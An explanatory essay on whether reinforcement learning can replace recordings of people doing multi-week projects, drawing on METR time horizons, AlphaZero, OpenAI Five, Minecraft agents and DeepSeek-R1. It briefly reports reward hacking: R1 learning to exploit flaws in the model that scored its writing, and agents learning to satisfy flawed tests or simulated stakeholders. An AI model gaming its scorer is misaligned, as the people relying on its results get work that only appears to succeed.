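# Does reinforcement learning make recordings of human long projects unnecessary?

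## What is the question, and what would a recording of a human project contain?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and picks the next command until it stops. As of late 2026, the best agents finish software tasks that would take a skilled person many hours. Developers train them on data that people produced and through practice, in which the agent attempts a task and a program scores the attempt. AI researchers disagree about whether practice is enough for agents to learn to do projects of several weeks, or whether agents also need step-by-step recordings of people doing such projects. Almost no such recordings exist, and they are slow to make, since recording a month-long project takes a person a month.

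Take a software migration. A company keeps its invoices in an old commercial database and wants them in PostgreSQL, a free one. One engineer gets the job and finishes it in four weeks. She leaves behind a new database layout, scripts that copy the data, altered application code and a set of tests, all of which pass. Anyone who reads these files can learn a good deal about how a finished migration looks. A recording of her four weeks might hold the following as well:

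- Days 1 to 3: she lists every program that reads the old database. She finds eleven and misses one.
- Days 4 to 7: she runs an automatic conversion tool on the old code. Most of it converts, but some invoices come out a cent wrong. After two days of patching she throws the converted code away.
- Day 8: she changes the plan. The two databases will run side by side for a week while a script compares them, and she drops the idea of switching over in one night.
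- Day 12: the script finds no differences. She doesn't believe it, plants a wrong row on purpose, and discovers that the script skips a table.
- Day 16: the finance department's monthly report breaks, because it was the program she missed. She asks how much the report matters and moves the switch date.
- Day 19: before switching, she rehearses going back to the old database.

The finished files contain neither the discarded code nor the planted row. A reader of the files would not learn that a clean result on day 12 deserved suspicion, or that two days was long enough to spend on patching. An agent that has to run a migration by itself needs to learn from some source when to doubt a clean result and when to stop patching.

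A step-by-step record of this kind is a recorded human trajectory. It contains the actions a person took, what she saw after each one, and what she decided and revised. If the engineer takes one recordable action a minute, such as running a command, opening a file or sending a message, she takes about 9,600 in four 40-hour weeks. Her reasons are harder to capture than her actions. Screen capture would show her planting the wrong row, but she would have to write notes or talk aloud for anyone to know why.

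Ordinary work leaves partial traces, such as version histories, tickets and chat messages, but these mostly record what succeeded. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers train a language model as fast as they can on standard hardware, is a well-documented example. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, its contributors have logged 82 improvements since May 2024 and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, interviewed two of the most active contributors and learned that they had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. METR very roughly estimates that each one-percent speedup took 16 hours of labour. The total speedup is 33-fold, or about 350 successive one-percent gains, so at that rate the 82 logged improvements represent some 5,600 hours of work. The rate probably did not hold from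 the start, when gains may have been easier, but even if the total were much smaller, most of the work would be missing from the log.

### Three ways a model learns

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of mostly human-written text. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The text includes an enormous number of finished products, such as code, manuals and papers, and some partial records of people working, such as forum threads in which they track down a fault together. A pretrained model has therefore learned a lot about migrations even if nobody ever recorded one.

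Behaviour cloning applies the same arithmetic to demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories by a person or by another model. At each step the model receives the history so far, $h_t$, and training makes the demonstrator's next action, $a_t$, more probable. Written out, training maximises

$$\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to an action. Every one of the engineer's 9,600 actions would teach the model something. Some of the lessons would be bad, because a model that clones her whole month also learns to spend two days patching code that she then threw away.

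Reinforcement learning from an outcome reward needs no demonstrator. It needs a verifier, meaning a test, program or judge that decides whether an attempt succeeded. One round of a simple version goes like this:

1. The agent attempts the same task eight times. It picks its actions partly at random, so the attempts differ. Each complete attempt is an episode.
2. The verifier scores each episode at the end, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Suppose two pass.
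3. The training program subtracts the average score, 0.25, from each result. The two passing episodes now count +0.75 each and the six failing ones −0.25 each.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that every action in the passing episodes becomes a little more probable, and every action in the failing ones a little less.
5. The agent tries again, on this task or another, with the adjusted parameters.

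With $R_i$ for the score of episode $i$ and $\bar R$ for the average, step 4 pushes up

$$\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)\sum_t \log \pi(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t}).$$

This is the behaviour-cloning formula with an extra factor in front. The agent clones its own attempts, and the score sets the strength and direction of each update.

The agent needs no demonstrations and can find methods that no person uses. But if all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, so every factor is zero and the agent learns nothing from the round. When an attempt passes, training reinforces all its actions equally. If an agent had done the migration exactly as the engineer did, the verdict in week four would have reinforced the useless patching as much as the planted row.

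### How long a task can agents finish now?

The usual measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete is the 50% time horizon. METR times skilled people on most of its test tasks, runs an agent six times on every task, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task is, and an agent may need far less time than the person did. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure, reported a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

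By February 2026 METR's time-horizon estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Opus had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could not tell where it would start to fail. In May METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its current figures, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. METR (2026) also had few human times for the longest tasks when it released the set, Time Horizon 1.1. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the other 26.

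METR's further update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The account is third-hand, because Faisal cites the news site The Information. The 16-hour warning concerned the older set of tasks, but Newsroom America describes the human times for the added long tasks as estimates, so "a work week" is best taken as a rough size.

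The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 up or down if the human times were off by as much as people's times differ from one another.

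A working month is about four work weeks, so getting there from one week takes two doublings. Starting from November 2026, they would take until mid-2027 at 3.6 months each, or until early 2028 at the older pace of seven months. Past growth may make this forecast too optimistic, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, he found that difficulty rises fairly evenly with each multiple of human time. This mildly supports the extrapolation, but only up to the length of his longest tasks, which are shorter than a month.

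Figures from real work are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish its researchers' tasks unaided. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about nine minutes at Google. By his count, horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's.

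Part of that gap comes from a difference in units. METR times people who, like new hires, don't know the project, and somebody who knows the code needs less time for the same job. METR also picks tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The engineer's migration begins with work roughly like the first week of a METR task, but then it also involves the finance department.

### Three claims under one slogan

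"Reinforcement learning makes human recordings unnecessary" can mean three things, which differ in how much human data they allow.

The boldest claim is that agents need no human data at all. Its model is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. For the migration, an agent would have to learn English, database languages and the purpose of an invoice from pass-or-fail verdicts alone.

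A more moderate claim is that agents need pretraining but no demonstrations of work. Its supporters can point to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose developers first showed that a pretrained model could learn to reason at length without human-written examples of reasoning. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent reinforcement-learning researchers, lean this way in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, where they expect agents to gain most of their abilities from their own experience. A review on the software blog emptysqua.re of METR's original paper makes a practical version of the claim. The reviewer is sure that within five years models will succeed half the time at month-long tasks that come with a test oracle, a procedure for checking the result, perhaps with only better prompting and better software around the model.

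The most cautious claim is that agents may need demonstrations of short work, lasting minutes or hours, but no recordings of multi-week projects, because reinforcement learning would extend the short skills to longer work. This depends largely on whether a long project is a chain of short ones. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. The migration includes both kinds of work. Rewriting one report takes a day and anybody could learn to do it separately, but the new plan on day 8 made sense only because of what had failed on days 4 to 7.

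The rise in horizons is consistent with both this cautious claim and the moderate one, so it doesn't show which is right. Developers publish little about their training data, so outsiders can't tell how many demonstrations they used to train a model that now handles a week's work, or how long those demonstrations were.

Doubts about reinforcement learning on long projects mostly start with the reward. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, finds that in both training and testing, a single reward or pass/fail check becomes less informative as the task gets longer, and that researchers respond by building signals for the individual steps. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, similarly complained in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that one number at the end reinforces every wrong turn on the way to a right answer.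 Others doubt that a usable verdict will exist at all. Reinforcement learning has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

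These are objections to learning from final verdicts alone. They support recording people only if a human record supplies the missing signal better than the alternatives, such as a second model that grades each step, a finer set of tests, or a person who reads the agent's work as it goes along.

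## What do game-playing systems show about learning without human examples?

The strongest claim, that agents need no human data at all, comes from board games. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. For decades, no program played the game well. Programmers could write rules of thumb for judging chess positions, but nobody found rules that worked for Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, programs had to learn Go either from databases of games or by playing.

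DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned by behaviour cloning from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players. It then improved through self-play, meaning games against versions of itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one.

A year later DeepMind dropped the human games, which had given AlphaGo a faster start. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but lost to it.

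AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained a separate copy for each game. They tested the chess and shogi copies against champion programs, and the Go copy against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero:

| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Opponent | Result of 100 games |
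|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero after three days of training | 60 wins, 40 losses |

AlphaZero also found the twelve most common human chess openings on its own, so human examples were unnecessary for these games. Whether they could also be unnecessary for learning to do a month of work depends on how AlphaZero learned.

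### How one game becomes many lessons

AlphaZero has a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes a position and gives two outputs: a probability for each legal move, and an estimate of how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The second output is a value function, a learned estimate partway through an episode of how well it will end. Here is how the program chooses and learns from one move, with invented numbers:

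1. The network gives move A a probability of 40% and move B a probability of 10%.
2. The search tries out 800 continuations on an internal copy of the board. Each continuation runs until it reaches a position that the search has not seen before, and the network estimates the value of that position. The search prefers moves that the network rates as probable, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves it has rarely tried.
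3. Continuations that begin with A tend to run into trouble a few moves later, and those that begin with B hold up. The search therefore returns to B more and more often. In the end it has tried B 480 times, A 200 times and all other moves 120 times.
4. The program turns these counts into new probabilities, 60% for B and 25% for A, and picks its move at those odds.
5. When the game is over, the rules give the result. For every position in the game, training moves the network's probabilities towards the search's probabilities, and its estimate towards the actual result.

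In symbols, training minimises

$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\|\theta\|^2,$$

where $z$ is the result of the game, $v$ the network's estimate, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ the search's probabilities and $\mathbf{p}$ the network's. The last term only keeps the parameters $\theta$ from growing too large.

The middle term of AlphaZero's loss is behaviour cloning. It trains the network to imitate the search, which plays better than the network alone because it looks ahead. So AlphaZero does learn from demonstrations, but it generates them itself.

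This gives the program much more to learn from than the final result alone. A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, so it yields 150 improved sets of move probabilities, each covering all the legal moves (around 250 on average), as well as the result. If the program blunders on move 90, the search can correct that move and leave the good moves before it alone. The outcome-reward method from the migration example would make all 150 moves in a lost game a little less probable, including the good ones.

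At first, the untrained network's estimates are useless. But even random games end, and the rules determine the result exactly, so the network can learn to evaluate positions near the end of a game. The search can then use those estimates to evaluate slightly earlier positions, so accurate estimates spread back towards the opening.

Self-play also gives a program an opponent of its own strength. A beginner program that plays only against Stockfish loses every game and learns nothing from the results. When a program plays against itself, its pass rate, the share of its attempts that succeed, stays near one half. In the arithmetic of the migration example, four of every eight episodes would then count +0.5 and four −0.5, and every episode would move the parameters. Because the opponent improves along with the program, self-play also provides a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that get harder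 as the program gets better, without anyone having to design it.

AlphaZero relied on these conditions:

- **A perfect simulator.** Silver and colleagues gave the program the exact rules, so the search could compute the position after any move and go back to the same position hundreds of times.
- **Exact rules for winning.** Nobody had to judge whether a checkmate was good enough.
- **Cheap repetition.** With 5,000 specialised chips generating the games, AlphaZero played nearly 1,400 games of chess a second.
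- **An opponent of equal strength**, available from the first game to the last.

### Longer games

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player sees only part of the map, and a match takes about 45 minutes. OpenAI's system for playing it, OpenAI Five, chose an action 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times a game. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) reports that it then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, counting games that the human team abandoned. The match rules were slightly simplified. For example, OpenAI Five could handle only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

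OpenAI Five did not learn from human games or use search. It played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against older versions. The training system processed about two million frames every two seconds, or tens of thousands of years of play over 180 days of training.

OpenAI's researchers supplied their knowledge of the game through the reward rather than through demonstrations. Every member of the team earned 5 points for a win. The agents also received process rewards, which are scores for intermediate steps. They earned 2.25 to 4.5 points for destroying a tower, depending on the tower, and 0.006 for each unit of gold, and they lost a point for dying. Because a team earns far more process rewards late in a game, the researchers shrank every reward except the one for winning by 40% for each ten minutes of play.

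They also changed how far ahead the agents looked. Reinforcement learning usually counts a reward for less the further away it is: a reward $k$ steps in the future is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The reward horizon is

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma},$$

where $T$ is the length of a step, here 0.133 seconds. With a horizon of three minutes, a reward three minutes away counts for about 37% of its full size. OpenAI Five began with a horizon of one minute and ended with 14. In a separate test, Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with longer ones. It improved up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. Twelve minutes is about 5,400 steps, so reinforcement learning can connect actions to consequences thousands of steps later if it has enough practice.

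Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment without the hand-made rewards, in which agents learned only from the win or loss at the end of each game. They expected this to fail, but the agents reached a skill rating of 155. By comparison, a rule-based program that beats beginners scores a little over 100, and the version that beat OG scored 254. A gap of about eight points means that the stronger side wins 80% of games. Learning was much slower than with the hand-made rewards, and the run was too small to show how far it could have gone. Self-play helped because one of the two sides wins every game, whereas an agent that fails at every migration has no successes to learn from.

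By contrast, DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from many human games. The survey *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes its training. DeepMind started with behaviour cloning on 971,000 replays from the top 22% of players, then used a smaller set from much stronger players, which raised the agent's win rate against a built-in bot by nine percentage points. DeepMind then used reinforcement learning in a league of agents that played one another. Some of these agents, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses in the others, and DeepMind regularly reset them to the version that had learned from humans to keep the strategies varied. Throughout, a penalty discouraged the agents from drifting too far from human play.

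The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players, according to *AI and Wargaming* (2020). An earlier version had reached gold level, the third of StarCraft II's seven leagues, by learning only from human replays. Each agent in that version's training league then gained up to 200 years of playing experience. In an experiment reported in DeepMind's 2019 *Nature* paper, agents trained without human data ended up far weaker than those trained with it.

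AlphaStar learned from human games and OpenAI Five did not, but both systems used human help with long-term investment. A StarCraft player decides early on which buildings and units to invest in, and little happens at first to show whether the choice was good. Statistics from human replays guided AlphaStar in these choices. The similar decision in Dota is which items to buy. Instead of learning this, OpenAI Five followed fixed shopping lists that its developers wrote, with random changes during training based on what people usually buy. Berner and colleagues believe that the agent could have learned to shop and would have played better for it, and they say they kept the scripts mostly for historical reasons. So it isn't proven that either game needed this help.

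StarCraft also had plenty of recorded games. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a later DeepMind project on learning from replays alone, reports that about 20 million are publicly available. No comparable collection of recordings exists for software migrations.

### Minecraft with and without human play

Minecraft is more like a long project than Dota is, because it can be played without an opponent and the player has to do things in order. To get a diamond, a player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world, chops wood, makes a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mines stone, and works up to iron tools before she can dig for diamonds. Like the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, Minecraft became a standard test of learning when successes are rare.

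In OpenAI's Video PreTraining project, agents played with a mouse and keyboard, as people do, at 20 actions a second. Random exploration almost never succeeds under these conditions. Chopping a single log takes 60 consecutive presses of the attack button, and an agent that presses it half the time at random manages that about once in a billion billion tries.

The internet has a huge number of Minecraft videos, but they show the screen and not the keys. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) paid contractors to play while software recorded their keys and mouse, and collected 1,962 hours. They used these recordings to train a model to guess which key a player had pressed at each moment from the video before and after it. The model got 90.6% of keypresses right, so they used it to label about 70,000 hours of web video, then trained an agent on the result by behaviour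 cloning. They later found that 100 hours of recorded play, which cost about $2,000, would have been nearly as good for the labelling. A small set of recordings that include the player's actions can therefore make a much larger set of videos without them usable for training.

They then used reinforcement learning to teach the agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, over about 1.3 million episodes, or some 25 years of play. The agent earned a reward for each item on the way to the pickaxe. The outcome depended on where it started:

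- An agent with random parameters earned almost nothing and never learned to collect logs reliably.
- An agent that had cloned the web videos learned everything up to mining iron ore and building a furnace. It never learned to smelt the iron, probably because it almost never did so by chance.
- An agent that had also cloned videos of the first minutes of play went much further. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20%, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. For human players with the same goal, the figures were 57%, 15% and 12%.

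In a further run, Baker and colleagues removed a penalty that kept the agent close to the model it had started from. The agent learned to chop wood and make planks, but it lost the later skills from the videos before it reached a point where they would have been useful.

A year later, an agent called DreamerV3 found diamonds with no human data. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes how it trains three networks at once: a world model that learns to predict what will happen after an action, a critic (or value function) that estimates how well things will go from there, and an actor that chooses the actions. The actor and critic learn from short sequences of imagined play generated by the world model, so each minute in the real game supports a lot of practice. The agent received rewards for twelve items on the way to a diamond.

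Every Minecraft agent that Hafner and colleagues trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at 36,000 steps per half hour. The other algorithms they tested got no further than an iron pickaxe. Training took nine days on one graphics chip, while Baker and colleagues had needed 720 chips for nine days.

DreamerV3 and the agent built by Baker and colleagues solved different problems, so comparing them doesn't show that human data was unnecessary. DreamerV3 used simpler controls, including a setting that makes blocks easier to break, because an agent that acts partly at random can hardly hold a key down for long enough. Hafner and colleagues also counted how many of their agents ever found a diamond, while Baker and colleagues counted how often their agent found one in a ten-minute episode. In both projects, people supplied knowledge by choosing which items earned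 a reward. DreamerV3 shows that an agent can learn a half-hour chain of dependent steps without demonstrations when the controls are manageable and people have chosen rewards for items along the way.

Unlike DreamerV3, its successor learned from human data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain Minecraft diamonds without practising in the game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024, since updated), an overview of the field, describes its training. The world model learned from 2,500 hours of human play, recorded with keys and mouse movements. The agent started with behaviour cloning, then improved through reinforcement learning entirely inside the world model. With a hundredth of the data, Dreamer 4 beat the earlier OpenAI agent that had learned only from recordings.

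DreamerV3 had about 1,400 hours of practice in the game and no recordings, while Dreamer 4 had 2,500 hours of recordings and no practice. The two systems used different controls, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that human recordings are most useful when practice is difficult or impossible, as it is for most month-long projects. The overview also compares Dreamer 4 to today's language models, which likewise learn from a large body of human data before they practise. By that comparison, Dreamer 4 is closer to a modern AI agent than AlphaZero is.

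### The argument for an era of experience

Silver led the AlphaGo and AlphaZero work, and in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* he and Sutton apply its lesson to general agents. They divide recent AI into eras. In the era of simulation, programs such as AlphaZero used reinforcement learning in closed worlds with precisely defined rewards, and could do nothing outside them. In the era of human data, language models became general by learning from text but lost the ability to discover things for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect the next era to combine the generality of language models with AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself.

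They think developers have used up most of the good human data in fields such as mathematics and coding, or soon will, and that imitation can't teach an agent what no person knows yet. They argue that an agent's own experience has neither limit, and that an agent produces better data as it improves. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check them. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then produced some 100 million more by reinforcement learning.

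The essay also says such agents would act over months or years, in what Silver and Sutton call streams of experience, and not just in short conversations as chatbots do. Their rewards would come from the results of their actions. A health assistant, for example, might learn from its user's sleep and heart rate. The common practice is instead to ask a person to rate an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement, and they argue that it stops an agent from finding any idea the rater would not have appreciated. A person can still provide the reward, but she should judge the result, for example by rating a cake after tasting it rather than from its recipe.

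The evidence in Silver and Sutton's essay is strongest for domains that resemble board games. A proof checker has exact rules, and an agent can easily use it millions of times. A health assistant has to wait months for feedback, which depends on many things besides its advice. AlphaProof also had those first 100,000 human proofs, so it supports the claim that experience can greatly outgrow a human starting set, but not that the starting set was unnecessary. Silver and Sutton do not say that anyone must give up pretraining, so their essay gives little support to the boldest claim.

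Agents might also learn from experience without any change to their parameters. In *Forage V2* (2026), which cites Sutton's argument, agents write down lessons from finished work in documents that later agents read. Unlike a parameter update, such a document can pass from one model to another, and a person can check it. On day 12 of the migration, for example, the agent might write, "Plant a wrong row before you trust the script."

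### How much of this carries over to a month of work

A four-week software migration meets some of AlphaZero's conditions. Developers can copy both databases onto a test machine, let an agent work on them, and then restore the original state. They can also save the state on day 7 and let the agent continue from it in several ways, much as AlphaZero's search returns to the same position.

Such a search would be slow, though. AlphaZero could search 800 continuations in a fraction of a second because each one needed only a few moves on an internal board and one estimate from the network. In the migration, the agent has to run conversion tools and tests. If each continuation took ten minutes, one decision would take a single machine more than five days, and the engineer made about 9,600 recordable actions. Developers could search only at the few decisions that matter most, if they or the agent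 knew which those were. The agent could also predict results instead of running commands, as Dreamer does, but then it would learn from its wrong predictions about what the tools do.

A test machine can't reproduce every part of the migration. The finance department runs its report once a month, and its staff decide how much a broken report matters. Developers could simulate the department with a language model, but the agent would then learn to satisfy that model. Self-play has a similar problem in Diplomacy, a board game that depends on negotiation, because human players don't negotiate like copies of the program.

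The migration also lacks exact rules for winning. The rules of chess are complete before anyone plays, but the engineer wrote the migration's tests during the project, and her comparison script skipped a table. An agent rewarded for a clean result from that script would have learned that the migration was finished on day 12. The developers would have to prepare hidden checks beforehand, including one for the twelfth program, which the engineer forgot.

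Whether repetition is practical depends on how many attempts an agent needs. If each attempt took a day of computing, 5,000 machines would need 24 years to make as many attempts as AlphaZero's 44 million games. But DreamerV3 needed the equivalent of only about 2,800 full-length episodes, and the same machines could make that many attempts in a day. A pretrained agent also begins with extensive knowledge of databases. Learning one migration by repetition may therefore be practical. The developers would still want hundreds of different migrations, so that the agent learned to migrate databases in general instead of repeating one solution, and someone would have to build and check each of them.

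The migration has no equally skilled opponent, and this may be the most important advantage of self-play that it lacks. A beginner in self-play faces another beginner and wins about half the time, but an old database is just as complex for a beginner as for an expert. If the agent fails every time, developers have to raise its pass rate some other way, such as with easier versions of the task, rewards for partial progress, or demonstrations. OpenAI Five used both self-play and rewards for partial progress, and the Minecraft agents, which had no opponent, all depended on rewards for partial progress.

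Office work is further from the games. A manager might spend a month preparing her company's annual budget. A program can check that the figures add up and that no department exceeds its limit. But she also has to learn which department heads have padded their requests, and she finds out how good the budget was only over the following year, when sales may fall for reasons nobody could have foreseen. She can't restart the negotiations from the same point to try a firmer opening offer, and the company prepares only one budget a year.

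## How much human data did reasoning models need?

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model starts with pretraining on human text, and the moderate claim is that it needs no demonstrations after that. The best evidence for this comes from reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Developers used to teach models to show their working mainly by behaviour cloning on human-written examples. The Chinese company DeepSeek skipped that stage when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1. It first described the work in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and later published a version in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

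### How R1-Zero practised

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. One round of reinforcement learning went like this:

1. The training program picked 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. A fixed template told it to reason first and then answer, and to put each part between its own pair of markers.
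2. A set of rules scored every answer. For a maths question, a program compared the final result with the known one. For a programming question, it ran the code on a set of tests. A separate score of equal weight rewarded the model for using the markers correctly.
3. For each question, the program compared each of the 16 scores with their average, as in the migration example, and then divided the difference by their standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores varied.
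4. It adjusted the parameters accordingly, but limited how far one update could move the model.

Ignoring the score for markers, if 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer counts +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it counts +3.87 and each wrong one −0.26, so a rare success has a strong effect.

No rule scored the reasoning itself, and DeepSeek's trials of process rewards and AlphaZero-style tree search had not worked at scale. The model wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 rounds, which took 512 chips a little over eight days. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000.

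DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students. The model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human entrant's. Its answers also became much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, and the model increasingly went back over its steps and tried other approaches. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after round 8,000. Some of that late change may be due to the developers doubling the maximum answer length at about round 8,200, when both scores and answer lengths jumped.

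DeepSeek says it skipped the human examples because the solutions people write often leave out reflection and checking, so a model that imitates them may not learn to do either. During training, R1-Zero came to check its work far more often, although DeepSeek gave it no recordings of people checking theirs.

### Where R1's demonstrations came from

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore added a supervised cold start, training on demonstrations before reinforcement learning, for R1, the model it intended people to use.

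Those demonstrations came mostly from R1-Zero. It answered thousands of questions several times each, and a filter kept the correct, readable answers. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it, using their versions as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek says it rewrote the reasoning mainly to give users a better experience. For example, it wanted the model to write "I" where R1-Zero tended to write "we".

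DeepSeek then gave the cold-started model a round of reinforcement learning, trained the base model on a much larger set of examples, and finished with more reinforcement learning. The scores at four points were:

| Test | R1-Zero, with no cold start | After R1's cold start | After reinforcement learning on top of it | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
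| CNMO 2024 (Chinese maths olympiad) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 2,029 |
| IFEval (following instructions on format) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |

R1-Zero did about as well as the final R1, or better, in mathematics and science. It did worse in programming contests and at following instructions, even though R1's demonstrations came mostly from R1-Zero's own answers.

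The cold start alone raised the base model's AIME score from about 15.6% to 59.0%, which is 70% of the improvement that R1-Zero needed 5.3 million attempts to make. So a few thousand demonstrations can replace a lot of practice, once somebody has them. But a few thousand worked answers can't contain much mathematics, so the base model must already have known most of what it needed.

DeepSeek also compared practice and demonstrations on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B. One copy scored 47.0% on the AIME after more than 10,000 rounds of reinforcement learning. Another copy, trained only to imitate about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1's help, scored 72.6%. Training a model on a stronger model's output is called distillation. DeepSeek reports that models distilled from a good teacher consistently do better than models that learn directly from human-written data.

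Human data remained more important for tasks such as writing, where no rule could score the answer. For these tasks, DeepSeek used human annotation to create training examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred rounds. With more rounds, the model learned to exploit flaws in the second model that scored its answers.

### What people still supplied

DeepSeek claims that R1-Zero needed no human-labelled reasoning, but the model still relied on a lot of human work, beginning with pretraining. The pretraining data consisted of web pages and e-books, including a large amount of mathematics and code. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model had therefore seen many examples of reasoning, and that this enabled it to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

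Some of those web pages also contained answers from OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero might have picked up its reasoning style from them. DeepSeek tested this with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, o1. After about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, while the ordinary instruction-trained version scored 7.9%. On the 2025 AIME, held after the model's release, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. So practice can lengthen and improve reasoning without examples from an earlier reasoning model.

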